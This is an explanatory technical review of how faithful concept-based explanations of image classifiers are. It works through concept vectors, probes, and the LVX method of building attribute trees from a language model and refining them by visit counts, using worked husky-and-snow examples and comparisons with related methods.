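# Faithfulness of concept-based explanations of neural network internals

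## What does a concept-based explanation claim about a network, and what would make it faithful?

A concept-based explanation describes what happens inside a neural network using concepts people already have words for, such as "pointed ears", "wheel" or "animal". A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations, adjusted during training on many examples until the output is mostly right. The numbers passed between these operations mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers try to match them with concepts. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) define a concept as any notion that natural language can describe, including "ear", "fluffy" and combinations such as "fluffy ear".

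Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Many of the explanations are trees that run from general concepts to specific ones. Such a tree is easy to read, but it is faithful only if it is true of the network. Faithfulness matters because people act on explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, the clinician may rely on the model for the wrong reasons.

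### From photograph to class score

An image classifier has two parts. The larger one, the feature extractor *g*, turns a photograph *x* into an embedding *z* = *g*(*x*), a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embedding is a point in a space with that many dimensions, so two photographs can be close together or far apart in that space. The smaller part, the head *h*, turns the embedding into one number per class, the class score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The whole classifier is *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)). *FACE* (2025), which describes a method for finding concepts automatically, uses this notation; some other papers swap the letters.

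The head is usually linear. For class *k* it computes

score*ₖ* = *wₖ* · *z* + *bₖ*

The score for a class is the sum of the numbers in the embedding, each multiplied by a weight for that class, plus a constant. A number whose weight is close to zero has almost no effect on the score.

Suppose a classifier has to tell huskies from beagles, and its embedding has only two numbers: how pointed the ears are, from 0 to 1, and how much snow there is, from 0 to 3. (Real embeddings do not come with labelled axes, which is where much of the difficulty lies.) Nearly all the huskies in the training photographs stood in snow, and training has produced this head:

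husky score = 0.1 × ears + 1 × snow − 1.5

The classifier outputs "husky" whenever the score is above zero. It labels a husky on grass a beagle (score −1.4) and a beagle in snow a husky (score 1.5). Snow determines the label, even though the classifier also represents ears accurately.

The idea goes back to an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The experimenters deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. Ten of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions. After they saw explanations that highlighted the relevant parts of each image, three trusted it, and the number who mentioned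 snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

### Finding a concept in the embedding space

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). If the input is a photograph, a person can supply that number by looking at it. An explanation of the network needs a second function that approximates the person's answers from the embedding alone. Researchers usually build this second function from a direction, a set of example points or a dictionary feature.

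The classic way to represent a concept is as a direction in the network's embedding space. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. They run both sets through the network and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of embeddings. The direction at right angles to that boundary is the "concept activation vector", and the further an embedding lies along it, the more of the concept it holds. This method produces a vector even for a meaningless collection of images, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose results are not consistent. A vector can also capture more than the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest. In the husky case, if most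 of the example photographs of pointed ears show huskies outdoors in winter, the "ears" vector will partly represent snow.

This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks learn to represent meaningful concepts as directions in their embedding spaces. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) adopts this hypothesis as a working assumption.

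A set of example points can represent a concept without a boundary. In *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, Yang and Wang (2024) collect 5 to 30 images for each concept from an image search or an image generator. They represent the concept by the embeddings of these support images, and measure a new image's distance to the concept as its distance to the nearest embedding. A variant that needs less computation uses the average of the embeddings instead.

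Dictionary features are learned first and named afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's embeddings from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) counts a feature as active on an input when its value is above zero. People name a feature by looking at the images that activate it. The dictionary holds more features than the embedding has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be linearly independent. A feature also does not always correspond to one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that where a network encodes something along a curved surface, SAEs tend to cover the surface with many small, partly redundant features, so no single feature shows its shape.

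### Attribute trees and class hierarchies

A class hierarchy has classes as its leaves and broader categories above them, with dog above husky and animal above dog. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) defines these links by implication. A category P is a parent of C if every C, without exception, is also a P.

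An attribute tree describes the members of a single class, whereas a class hierarchy describes how classes relate to one another. For example, a husky has a head, the head has ears, and the ears are pointed. In Yang and Wang's version, the predicted class is the root, and the attributes run from the whole object down to its details. The links mean "has" rather than "is a", and they allow exceptions. A husky whose ears are out of the frame is still a husky, and many animals with pointed ears are not huskies. The same attribute can also appear in the trees of many classes.

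Explanations also differ in scope. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern the prediction for one input and consider only the model's behaviour near that input, from global explanations, which describe trends across many or all inputs. An attribute tree can provide both, since the full tree for "husky" describes the class and the path that one photograph takes through it describes that photograph. Local explanations do not simply add up to a global one. Kim and colleagues point out that two of them can contradict each other within the same class. For a husky photographed in snow, "it has pointed ears and there is snow" is an acceptable explanation of the prediction, but it is wrong as an account of the class because huskies are also photographed on grass.

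### Faithful or merely plausible

A tree that explains "husky" by ears, muzzle and tail would satisfy most readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce output that sounds right but need not reflect what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing the two qualities is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the actual basis for the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful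 explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model, since if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations make users better at their task does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer.

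Bjøru and colleagues note that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it agrees with what they expected, which favours explanations that confirm prior beliefs. The choice of concepts can also make an explanation less faithful. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, warn that any fixed list of concepts may miss important parts of the computation. For example, if a network identifies huskies partly by the snow in the background, a list containing only parts of a dog cannot reveal this, however carefully it is matched to the network.

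*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets the strictest standard for whether an explanation matches the model. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the actual algorithms inside networks. The paper separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps agree as well. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a given distribution of data to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's own. The rule "husky if it has pointed ears" would agree with the husky classifier on nearly every training photograph but get the intermediate step wrong.

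By that standard, a concept tree is a partial description at best. It usually describes one layer, the embedding, but not how the network produced it. This need not be a serious objection, because both pairs of authors treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they ask for ways to tell when one is faithful enough to be useful. Shanklin and colleagues add that the general requirement leaves much unspecified. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what one takes it to claim about the model, which is one reason numerical faithfulness scores can disagree. A concept tree could be taken to make any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

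### Carried, organised, used

The weakest claim is that the concept can be read from the network's embeddings. The standard test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from the embedding. The husky classifier passes this test easily because the first number in its embedding represents the ears.

Real networks also often carry a concept even when their decisions go wrong. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water, which a network has to classify by bird. They trained one network on images where bird and background always agreed. On test images, its accuracy was 38.4% for the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network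 reached 94%, so it had learned to recognise the birds. But in another experiment they stacked an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, on top of a harder one. When the harder image was a car or truck and the digit always gave the answer away in training, a probe could no longer recover the harder image well, so whether a network carries a concept has to be checked case by case.

A stronger claim is that the embeddings are organised like the tree. In a class hierarchy, this means that huskies lie nearer to beagles than to snowmobiles. In an attribute tree, it means that photographs of pointed ears form a region within the photographs of ears. The husky classifier's embeddings are not organised this way, because a husky in snow at (1, 3) is 1 unit from a beagle in snow at (0, 3) but 3 units from a husky on grass at (1, 0). Grouping the embeddings by distance therefore produces a snowy group and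 a grassy group.

Lee and colleagues reproduce a class hierarchy that researchers extracted from the last layer of a small network, and it groups classes by their typical backgrounds rather than by zoology. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, make a related point about WordNet, a lexical database that often supplies the human version of such trees. WordNet places birds closer to cats than to planes because birds and cats are animals, but in photographs birds are closer to planes because both are in the sky. A tree that puts birds next to planes may therefore be faithful to the network even if it looks wrong to a person.

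Organisation in this sense is somewhat fragile, though, because two networks can give every photograph the same score and still organise their embeddings differently. Stretching the ears axis of the husky classifier tenfold and dividing its weight by ten leaves every score unchanged, but distance now groups the photographs by ears.

The strongest claim is that the decision uses the concept, so that the class score would change if the concept did. In the husky classifier, removing pointed ears lowers the score by 0.1 and changes none of the answers, while removing the snow lowers it by 3. With a linear head, the effect of a small step along a concept's direction is the dot product of the weight vector and that direction, which is the same for every photograph. The size of the effect matters here, but Kim and colleagues' summary score counts only how often the effect is positive. Ears and snow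 would therefore both get the maximum score, though the paper mentions that one could take the magnitude into account.

None of this follows from the embeddings alone. Kirichenko and colleagues repaired their networks by retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images where background and label did not go together, and left the feature extractor untouched. The same repair to the husky classifier might give the head 3 × ears + 0 × snow − 1.5:

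| Photograph | Embedding (ears, snow) | Husky score, original head | Husky score, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | (1, 3) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Husky on grass | (1, 0) | −1.4 | 1.5 |
| Beagle in snow | (0, 3) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Beagle on grass | (0, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The classifier now relies on ears instead of snow, but all four embeddings are unchanged. A test based only on the embeddings gives the same result before and after the repair, so it cannot show which feature the classifier relies on.

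The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that a probe's high accuracy does not show that a concept matters to the output, because the probe may have found something that merely correlates with the concept, and because later layers may never use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that probe accuracy can mislead in both directions, using a network that counts objects in an image and keeps a separate vector for each image patch. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping in the vectors from an image with a different count had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but the same swap could change the answer from one to two. A poor probe result is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use what a patch holds.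 To find out, one has to intervene by changing something inside the network and watching the output.

Descriptions of published trees sometimes go beyond what the trees' construction can support. Yang and Wang rightly question whether a model that answers "dog" is picking up the wet nose and the floppy ear. They then describe their tree as revealing "the sequence of visual attributes that influenced the model's classification", which is a claim about what the model uses. But the path through the tree comes from distances between embeddings, and the head only chooses which class's tree to consult.

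## How is an attribute tree built from a language model and refined by what the network recognises?

Yang and Wang build their attribute trees with LVX ("Language Model as Visual Explainer"), a method they presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. LVX starts from a trained image classifier and leaves it unchanged. A language model such as ChatGPT writes a first tree for each class. LVX then prunes and extends each tree according to where the classifier places its training images in the embedding space. Yang and Wang built trees for 12 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in 10 classes), 11 trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 8 trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes).

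LVX gets attribute names from a language model, then searches the network's embedding space for the places that correspond to them. An ordinary image classifier learns from pixels and class labels, so it has no name for a wet nose or a floppy ear even if it represents both. Grouping its embeddings into a hierarchy does not solve this, because the groups come without names.

### The language model's first draft

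LVX gives the language model a worked example for one class (a deer, in Yang and Wang's illustration), followed by an unfinished sentence about another, such as "this is a seal because". The model copies the example's format and returns a nested list with four main branches: Concepts, Substances, Attributes and Environments. For the seal, Substances contains flippers, fur and teeth, and Environments contains coastal areas. Attributes, which is split into head and body, contains a round head, a small black nose, large dark eyes and a short, rounded tail. The tree has the same nesting as the list, with "seal" at the root. A second prompt has the model rewrite each entry as a sentence, such as "A seal's eyes are dark."

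The Environments branch is a useful precaution because it gives the tree a place for background cues, such as the snow behind the huskies, if the language model lists them. If the network relies on something the language model would never list, such as a photographer's watermark, the first tree has no node for it. Later steps are unlikely to add one, since every new node also comes from the language model.

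At this point the tree contains general knowledge about seals and nothing about any network. The prompt includes only the name of the class, so two classifiers that recognise seals in different ways start from the same draft. Yang and Wang acknowledge that the first tree may not represent the model accurately, and they rely on refinement to correct it. The draft can also contain properties that no photograph shows, such as "sensitive", which is listed under "ears" in the deer example.

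### Support images

LVX gets the 5 to 30 support images for each node by sending the node's text to Bing's image search or to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It then filters the images using CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Three versions of CLIP score each image against the text, and LVX keeps the image if the average score is above 0.5. Yang and Wang clarified ambiguous words by hand, so that "crane (bird)" and "crane (machine)" bring up different images. Some faults remain, since an image of a dog's long tail usually shows the rest of the dog as well.

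The classifier that LVX is meant to explain embeds the remaining pictures, and these embeddings form the node's set *P*. The pictures serve only as reference points in the embedding space, and the classifier never trains on them.

This step ties a tree to one particular network. Yang and Wang use the same pool of pictures for every network they explain, so two networks can share the words and pictures but place the pictures differently in their feature spaces. The CIFAR-10 pool holds 14,024 pictures for 289 attributes, or about 49 per attribute. The ImageNet pool holds 142,034 pictures for 26,928 attributes, or only about 5 per attribute, which is not many for marking out a concept in a space with so many dimensions.

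The method can work without web searches or image generators. For a network that diagnoses chest X-rays, Yang and Wang took the support images from the network's own training data. They used MedCLIP, a medical counterpart of CLIP, to find the X-rays that best matched each attribute.

### Measuring how close an image is to a concept

Once every node has its set of embeddings, LVX can measure how close any other image is to it. For an image with embedding *q* and a single support image with embedding *p*, the distance is

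*d*(*q*, *p*) = −log(1 + 1/‖*q* − *p*‖²)

where ‖*q* − *p*‖² is the ordinary squared distance between the two points. The distance from the image to the whole node is the smallest of these values:

*D*(*q*, *P*) = min *d*(*q*, *p*) over all *p* in *P*

Suppose the language model's tree for "dog" has just three nodes below the root, for tail, nose and collar. A photograph of a dog goes through the classifier, and LVX finds the nearest support image for each node:

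| Node | Squared distance to nearest support image | 1 + 1/squared distance | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 1 | 2 | −0.693 |
| Nose | 4 | 1.25 | −0.223 |
| Collar | 9 | 1.111 | −0.105 |

Unlike ordinary distances, the values are all negative, and the lowest one marks the nearest node, which here is the tail. *D* rises towards zero but never reaches it as an image moves away from a node, and falls without limit as the image approaches a support image. The formula would fail if the two points coincided, so in practice Yang and Wang use −log((‖*q* − *p*‖² + 1)/(‖*q* − *p*‖² + *ε*)), where *ε* is a small positive number that keeps the result finite.

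The logarithm makes *D* more sensitive to differences between small distances than between large ones. Raising the squared distance from 1 to 4 changes *D* by 0.47, while raising it from 4 to 9 changes it by only 0.12. *D* always rises with squared distance, so plain squared distance would assign each image to the same node as *D* does. The choice of formula matters only when the values are averaged, as in MSCD (Model-induced Sample-Concept Distance), Yang and Wang's faithfulness score.

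Taking the minimum has a larger effect. If the tail node has five support images at squared distances of 1, 6, 8, 12 and 20 from the photograph, only the distance of 1 counts. Yang and Wang describe this measure as resilient to outliers, and it does ignore support images that are far from everything, but it doesn't protect against a misleading support image that is close. For example, one picture of a whole dog among the tail pictures could cause most photographs of dogs to match the tail node.

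The formula comes from ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images by comparing them with learned examples (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018, *This Looks Like That*). ProtoPNet divides an image into a grid of patches, typically 7 by 7, and compares each patch with a set of prototypes, 10 for each class. Each prototype is the embedding of a patch from a training image. The similarity between a patch and a prototype is log((‖*z* − *p*‖² + 1)/(‖*z* − *p*‖² + *ε*)), where *z* is the patch's embedding and *p* is the prototype. This is LVX's distance with the sign reversed. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 (a squared distance of about 0.02) against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 (about 0.31) against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

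LVX adds names, which ProtoPNet's prototypes lack, but it loses two properties that make the formula informative in ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet compares patches, so a match refers to a particular part of the picture. LVX compares whole images, so a photograph of a dog can be close to a picture of a tail because of the grass, the lighting or the pose. ProtoPNet's similarities also feed directly into the class score, with initial weights of 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes. Chen and colleagues could therefore claim that their network uses its explanations when it classifies. In LVX, the classifier produces its answer without the tree, and the distances are computed afterwards.

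### Refinement by visits

LVX now uses the training images to find out which nodes suit the network. Each training image goes to the tree of its true class, even if the classifier gets that image wrong, and LVX assigns it to the nearest node. The visit count of a node is the number of images that land there:

*C*(*v*) = number of training images *x* of the class for which *v* is the node with the smallest *D*(*g*(*x*), *Pᵥ*)

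where *Pᵥ* is the set of support embeddings for node *v*. The search covers every node in the tree. An image can land on "floppy ears" without first having to be close to "ears", so the links between nodes play no part in the assignment.

Yang and Wang interpret a rarely visited node as an attribute that the network seldom recognises, and a frequently visited node as one that it recognises well. In each round LVX ranks the nodes by their visits and makes up to three kinds of change:

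- It removes the least visited nodes, together with all their children.
- It asks the language model to add finer visual attributes to the most visited node.
- If two classes share a node, as humans and dogs share "ear", it asks the language model to explain how the ear of one differs from the ear of the other.

LVX then collects support images for any new nodes, runs them through the classifier and starts the next round. Yang and Wang ran five rounds for every network.

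In the dog example, suppose that 100 training images of dogs go through the tree, and 62 land on the tail, 33 on the nose and 5 on the collar. LVX removes the collar and prompts the language model for more detail about the tail, and the model might add "bushy" and "curled". In the larger dog tree in the published illustration, the rarely visited branch is the muzzle, with "broad" and "narrow" below it. LVX removes that branch and adds "pink", "brown" and "mottled" to "nose colour", which previously contained only "black".

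The husky classifier, with its embedding of ears and snow, shows how this can improve a tree. Suppose the language model's draft has a node for pointed ears and a node for snow. The support images for the ears node show pointed-eared dogs indoors, at (1, 0), and those for the snow node show empty snowy landscapes, at (0, 3). A husky in snow, at (1, 3), has a squared distance of 9 to the ears node and 1 to the snow node, so it is assigned to the snow node. If 95 of the 100 training huskies stand in snow, the snow node gets 95 visits and the ears node gets 5. Refinement then removes the ears node and prompts the language model for more detail about snow. The refined tree is closer to how this classifier works, although the draft would have satisfied most readers.

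The correction works only by coincidence, though, because the visit counts don't depend on the classifier's head. The version with the retrained head, which relies on ears, would get the same counts, so refinement would still remove ears, even though they are the only cue that version uses.

#### What a low count means

A visit count is also a rather indirect measure of recognition. If only 5 of the 100 dogs wear collars, the collar's 5 visits reflect how rare collars are in the photographs, not how well the network recognises them. Each image counts for only one node, however many attributes it shows. If 40 dogs wear collars and the network represents all of them clearly, the collar still gets only 5 visits when 35 of those photographs lie even closer to a picture of a tail. LVX removes the collar in both cases.

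The rule also ranks nodes only relative to one another, so it gives no sign of when a tree needs no further changes. If the three nodes had received 34, 33 and 33 visits, LVX would still go on pruning and growing. Yang and Wang also tried a fixed threshold, removing a concept if the network's activations responded too weakly, on average, to generated images of it. Ranking avoids the difficulty of choosing that threshold. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the average tree depth ranged from 6.0 levels with the lowest threshold to 1.4 with the highest, compared with 4.2 for visit counts.

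A parent node can also get few visits because the images land on its children instead. After the first round, the dog tree has a "tail" node, with "bushy" and "curled" below it, and a "nose" node. Suppose that 34 of the same 100 images now land on "bushy", 21 on "curled", 9 on "tail" itself and 36 on "nose". The rule removes the least visited node together with its children, so if LVX followed this rule literally, it would delete "tail" and both its children, where 64 of the images had landed. Adding the children's visits to the parent's count would prevent this, but Yang and Wang's formula counts each node separately, and their pseudocode doesn't add the visits either.

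The pseudocode also removes only one node per class in each round. Five rounds therefore remove at most five branches from a tree that, on ImageNet, has about 27 attributes on average. Unless those branches are large, much of the finished tree keeps the language model's original wording and arrangement.

#### What the network contributes

Yang and Wang compare their procedure, LVX, to the way people learn. Someone who knows that dogs have furry tails, and then sees a dog with a hairless one, adds hairless tails to what they know about dogs. However, LVX grows the tree where many images already land, not in response to an unfamiliar observation, and the new attributes come from the language model's general knowledge. The language model receives the name of a class and the name of a node, without any picture or embedding. The only information this gives it about the network is that the node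 came first in the ranking.

The network therefore affects only which of the language model's proposals LVX keeps and which it develops in more detail. The network does not supply concepts or rearrange the tree. If a network grouped bushy tails with furry ears because they share a texture, visit counts could not reveal this, because LVX cannot move a node from one branch to another.

### Explaining a prediction

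For a new image, the classifier predicts a class, and LVX takes the tree for that class. It computes the distance from the image to every node and selects the *k* nearest. Yang and Wang's published examples show the five nearest nodes. LVX then traces the path from the root to each selected node and merges the paths into one small tree, which is the explanation. This is quick because it needs only distance calculations and no further prompts to the language model.

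Suppose the classifier labels a new photograph "dog", and the squared distances are 0.5 to "bushy", 2 to "nose", 3 to "tail" and 8 to "curled". With *k* = 2, LVX selects "bushy" and "nose". The explanation has two branches, one from "dog" to "tail" to "bushy" and one from "dog" to "nose". "Tail" appears because it lies on the path to "bushy", although it is not one of the two nearest nodes. An inner node can therefore enter an explanation without evidence of its own, just because the language model put a selected node beneath it.

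LVX always returns *k* attributes, however far they are from the image. The explanation is the same size for a photograph that resembles none of the support images as for one that closely resembles several. The distances would distinguish the two cases, but the finished tree omits them and contains only words.

The explanation also describes the predicted class even when the prediction is wrong. In one of Yang and Wang's examples, a vision transformer labels a white shark a killer whale. LVX uses the tree for killer whales and returns attributes including "fins", which both animals have, and "wide tail flukes", which the shark doesn't have. Yang and Wang take the second attribute as a sign of where the model went wrong. That is reasonable to investigate, but LVX could return only killer whale attributes because it never used the tree for sharks, so the result cannot show whether the image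 was closer to the shark's attributes than to the killer whale's.

The chest X-ray network can report several of 14 diseases at once, so LVX builds a separate tree for each disease it reports and joins the trees under a common root. Yang and Wang also retrain the network with the explanations as extra labels, but this produces a different network from the one LVX was meant to explain.

Yang and Wang acknowledge that the language model may supply false information and that LVX uses only the last embedding layer. Because of the second limitation, the path from "head" down to "nose" and "black nose" doesn't show that the network works through these details in order. All three nodes are sets of points in the same layer, and LVX measures them in the same way.

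### Other ways of selecting a language model's concepts

Several later methods also start with a language model's list of concepts but use a different test to decide which ones apply to an existing network. Although these methods produce lists rather than trees, their tests could in principle replace the visit count.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that experiments on a classifier. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that produce the highest confidence for a class, generate new images from a text prompt, or edit an existing image and compare the classifier's confidence before and after. To test whether the dog classifier relies on collars, the agent could edit the collar out of a photograph of a dog and check whether the confidence falls. Unlike a visit count, this test includes the classifier's head, and it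 does not matter how many dogs in the training set wore collars.

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) combines concepts from two sources. A language model lists about ten general visual concepts for a class, each one to three words long, such as "large eyes". A second model, which takes both the image and text as input, adds specific details visible in that image. This makes up for a weakness of LVX, whose language model receives no images and so tends to list what is typical of a class. The method then judges concepts by a directional derivative, the rate at which a prediction changes for a small step in a given direction.

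Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, let the network's activations do more of the selecting. A language model proposes 25 concepts per class, after a filter has removed vague terms, near-duplicates and anything that overlaps with the name of the class. CLIP then estimates where in each image each concept appears. To do this, the method draws a small red circle at one location after another and measures how well the marked image matches the concept's name. The result is a table *S* with a row for every location and a column for every concept. A second table, *A*, holds the classifier's own activations at the same locations. The method keeps *S* fixed and looks for a table *W*, with no negative entries, that makes

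*A* ≈ *S* *W*ᵀ

as accurate as possible. Each column of *W* is then a pattern of activations that goes with one named concept. If the classifier's activations do not vary with the places where CLIP finds whiskers, the whiskers column will contribute little to the reconstruction. When a new image arrives, the method works out how much of each pattern it contains from the classifier's activations alone, without CLIP.

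This test has two advantages over counting visits. It can divide credit among several concepts in the same image, whereas LVX counts each image toward a single node. It also fits the concepts jointly, so a concept gets no credit for lying near many images if other concepts explain the activations better. Like the visit count, the fitting step does not use the head.

Akash and colleagues use the head when they evaluate the result, inserting or removing the most important concepts and measuring how much of the classifier's performance returns or disappears. On 500 ImageNet classes, their method scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. FACE, which finds concepts without names and adjusts them to match the classifier's output, scored 0.952 and 0.939. Starting from a language model's vocabulary therefore led to a worse deletion score, which Akash and colleagues attribute to FACE's freedom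 to use any direction that affects the decision, named or not. When they dropped the fixed table *S* and let the method learn both tables, accuracy stayed the same but the deletion score fell sharply.

### Trees that belong to a new classifier

LVX explains an existing network. In *LLM-based Hierarchical Concept Decomposition for Interpretable Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Qu and Yatskar (2024) show that a language model's tree can also be the basis for a new classifier. Their classifier distinguishes similar classes within one domain, such as dog breeds or car models.

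GPT-4 first breaks the domain down into visible parts. A dog, for example, has a head, the head has a mouth and the mouth has a tongue. For each part, GPT-4 lists three to seven attributes, such as size, shape and colour. It then fills in the values for each class and, in response to three follow-up prompts, separates alternatives, standardises the wording and removes repetitions. All the classes in a domain share the same parts and attributes and differ only in the values, which makes their trees easy to compare. In LVX, each class has its own tree, and only the contrasting question about shared nodes relates one tree to another.

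Each value becomes a short description, and CLIP measures how similar an image is to each description. The new classifier receives only these similarity scores. It has a separate linear classifier for each part, such as the eyes or ears, which predicts the class from that part's scores. The system adds up the predicted probabilities and chooses the class with the highest total. This method has no refinement by visits, because there is no earlier network for the tree to match.

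Qu and Yatskar tested the system on 20 classes from each of six datasets. Its accuracy ranged from 0.783 on aircraft to 0.974 on cars. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings did slightly better on aircraft, birds and flowers, and slightly worse on cars, dogs and food, so making decisions through the tree lost little accuracy. In a version with a single linear classifier, scores for whole attributes gave better results than the finer scores for individual values on all six datasets.

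One of their demonstrations shows why a tree used in the decision can still be hard to interpret. The system correctly identifies a photograph of a dandelion. Of its 18 part classifiers, 16 predict "dandelion", while those for the anther and the petal predict "tulip". The nectary classifier gives the highest probability, 1.0, although a nectary is a tiny gland deep inside the flower that an ordinary photograph doesn't show. This is possible because CLIP compares the whole image with each description, so a part classifier can identify the flower without the part being visible. For the flower's stalk, the description "15-60 cm" contributes 0.127 and "green" contributes 0.132, even though you can't tell a length in centimetres from a photograph without a scale. Qu and Yatskar found that attributes were generally almost equally important. They did not test the explanations on people, which they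 list as a limitation.

In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), the classifier should extract concepts that form a single path from the root of the tree, such as animal, furry and short muzzle for a cat, and classify the image using only those. LVX can take the five nearest nodes from anywhere in the tree, and it fills in the paths afterwards.

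The order of the steps can also be reversed. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) builds its hierarchy bottom-up from CLIP embeddings by repeatedly merging the two closest nodes. It then removes the inner nodes with the smallest merge distances, which leaves fewer and broader categories. A language model then labels each remaining node from the list of classes under it, so the language model has no influence on which classes are grouped together.

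## How can a concept tree be read out of the network's own representations?

LVX starts with words and searches the embedding space for matching locations. The opposite approach groups nearby representations first and labels the groups afterwards, so no language model influences the shape of the tree. Most trees built this way are class hierarchies, not attribute trees.

### A tree from the weights of the head

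Wan and colleagues did this in 2020 with neural-backed decision trees. They began with the head of a trained classifier, which has one weight vector *wₖ* for each class. Two classes with similar weight vectors get high scores from similar embeddings. For example, if the head gives both huskies and snowmobiles a large weight on snow, their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

Wan and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, then repeatedly merge the two closest classes or groups until only one group remains. This procedure, called agglomerative clustering, produces a binary tree that records the merges. The tree depends on the head, unlike LVX's visit counts.

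The tree can also classify images. Each inner node gets the average of the weight vectors of the classes below it. An image starts at the root and moves at each step to the child whose vector has the larger dot product with the image's embedding. Because the dot product is linear, a node's score is the average score of the classes below it.

This averaging can change the answer. Suppose a photograph of a husky gets these scores:

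| Group | Class scores | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Husky 5, beagle −1 | 2 |
| Vehicles | Snowmobile 2.3, truck 2.1 | 2.2 |

The ordinary classifier outputs "husky" by a wide margin, but the tree sends the photograph to the vehicles, because their score of 2.2 is higher than the dogs' score of 2, and then to the snowmobile. Wan and colleagues therefore prefer a softer rule, which turns the scores at each node into probabilities and multiplies them along each path. At the root, the dogs get 0.45 and the vehicles 0.55. The husky has nearly all of the dogs' probability, so it ends up with 0.45 and the snowmobile with 0.30, and the tree correctly outputs "husky".

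The softer rule was not enough on larger problems. Wan and colleagues report these accuracies for ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier (Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes):

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Tree, one step at a time | Tree, multiplied probabilities | Multiplied probabilities after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.32% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 57.63% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
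| Tiny ImageNet | 64.13% | 39.57% | 45.51% | 63.77% |

The last column comes from networks that Wan and colleagues retrained with an extra penalty for giving the correct path a low probability, so its high accuracy does not apply to the original networks. The middle columns cover the original networks, where the tree is considerably less accurate than the classifier. High accuracy after retraining is also weak evidence about how the original network was organised, because a tree taken from WordNet reached 74.08% on CIFAR-100, only three points less than the network's own tree.

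Retraining seems to change what the network has learned as well. Wan and colleagues showed networks trained on CIFAR-10 images from 71 Tiny ImageNet classes, all animals or vehicles. The original network's answer was in the correct category 66.08% of the time, compared with 74.79% for the retrained network.

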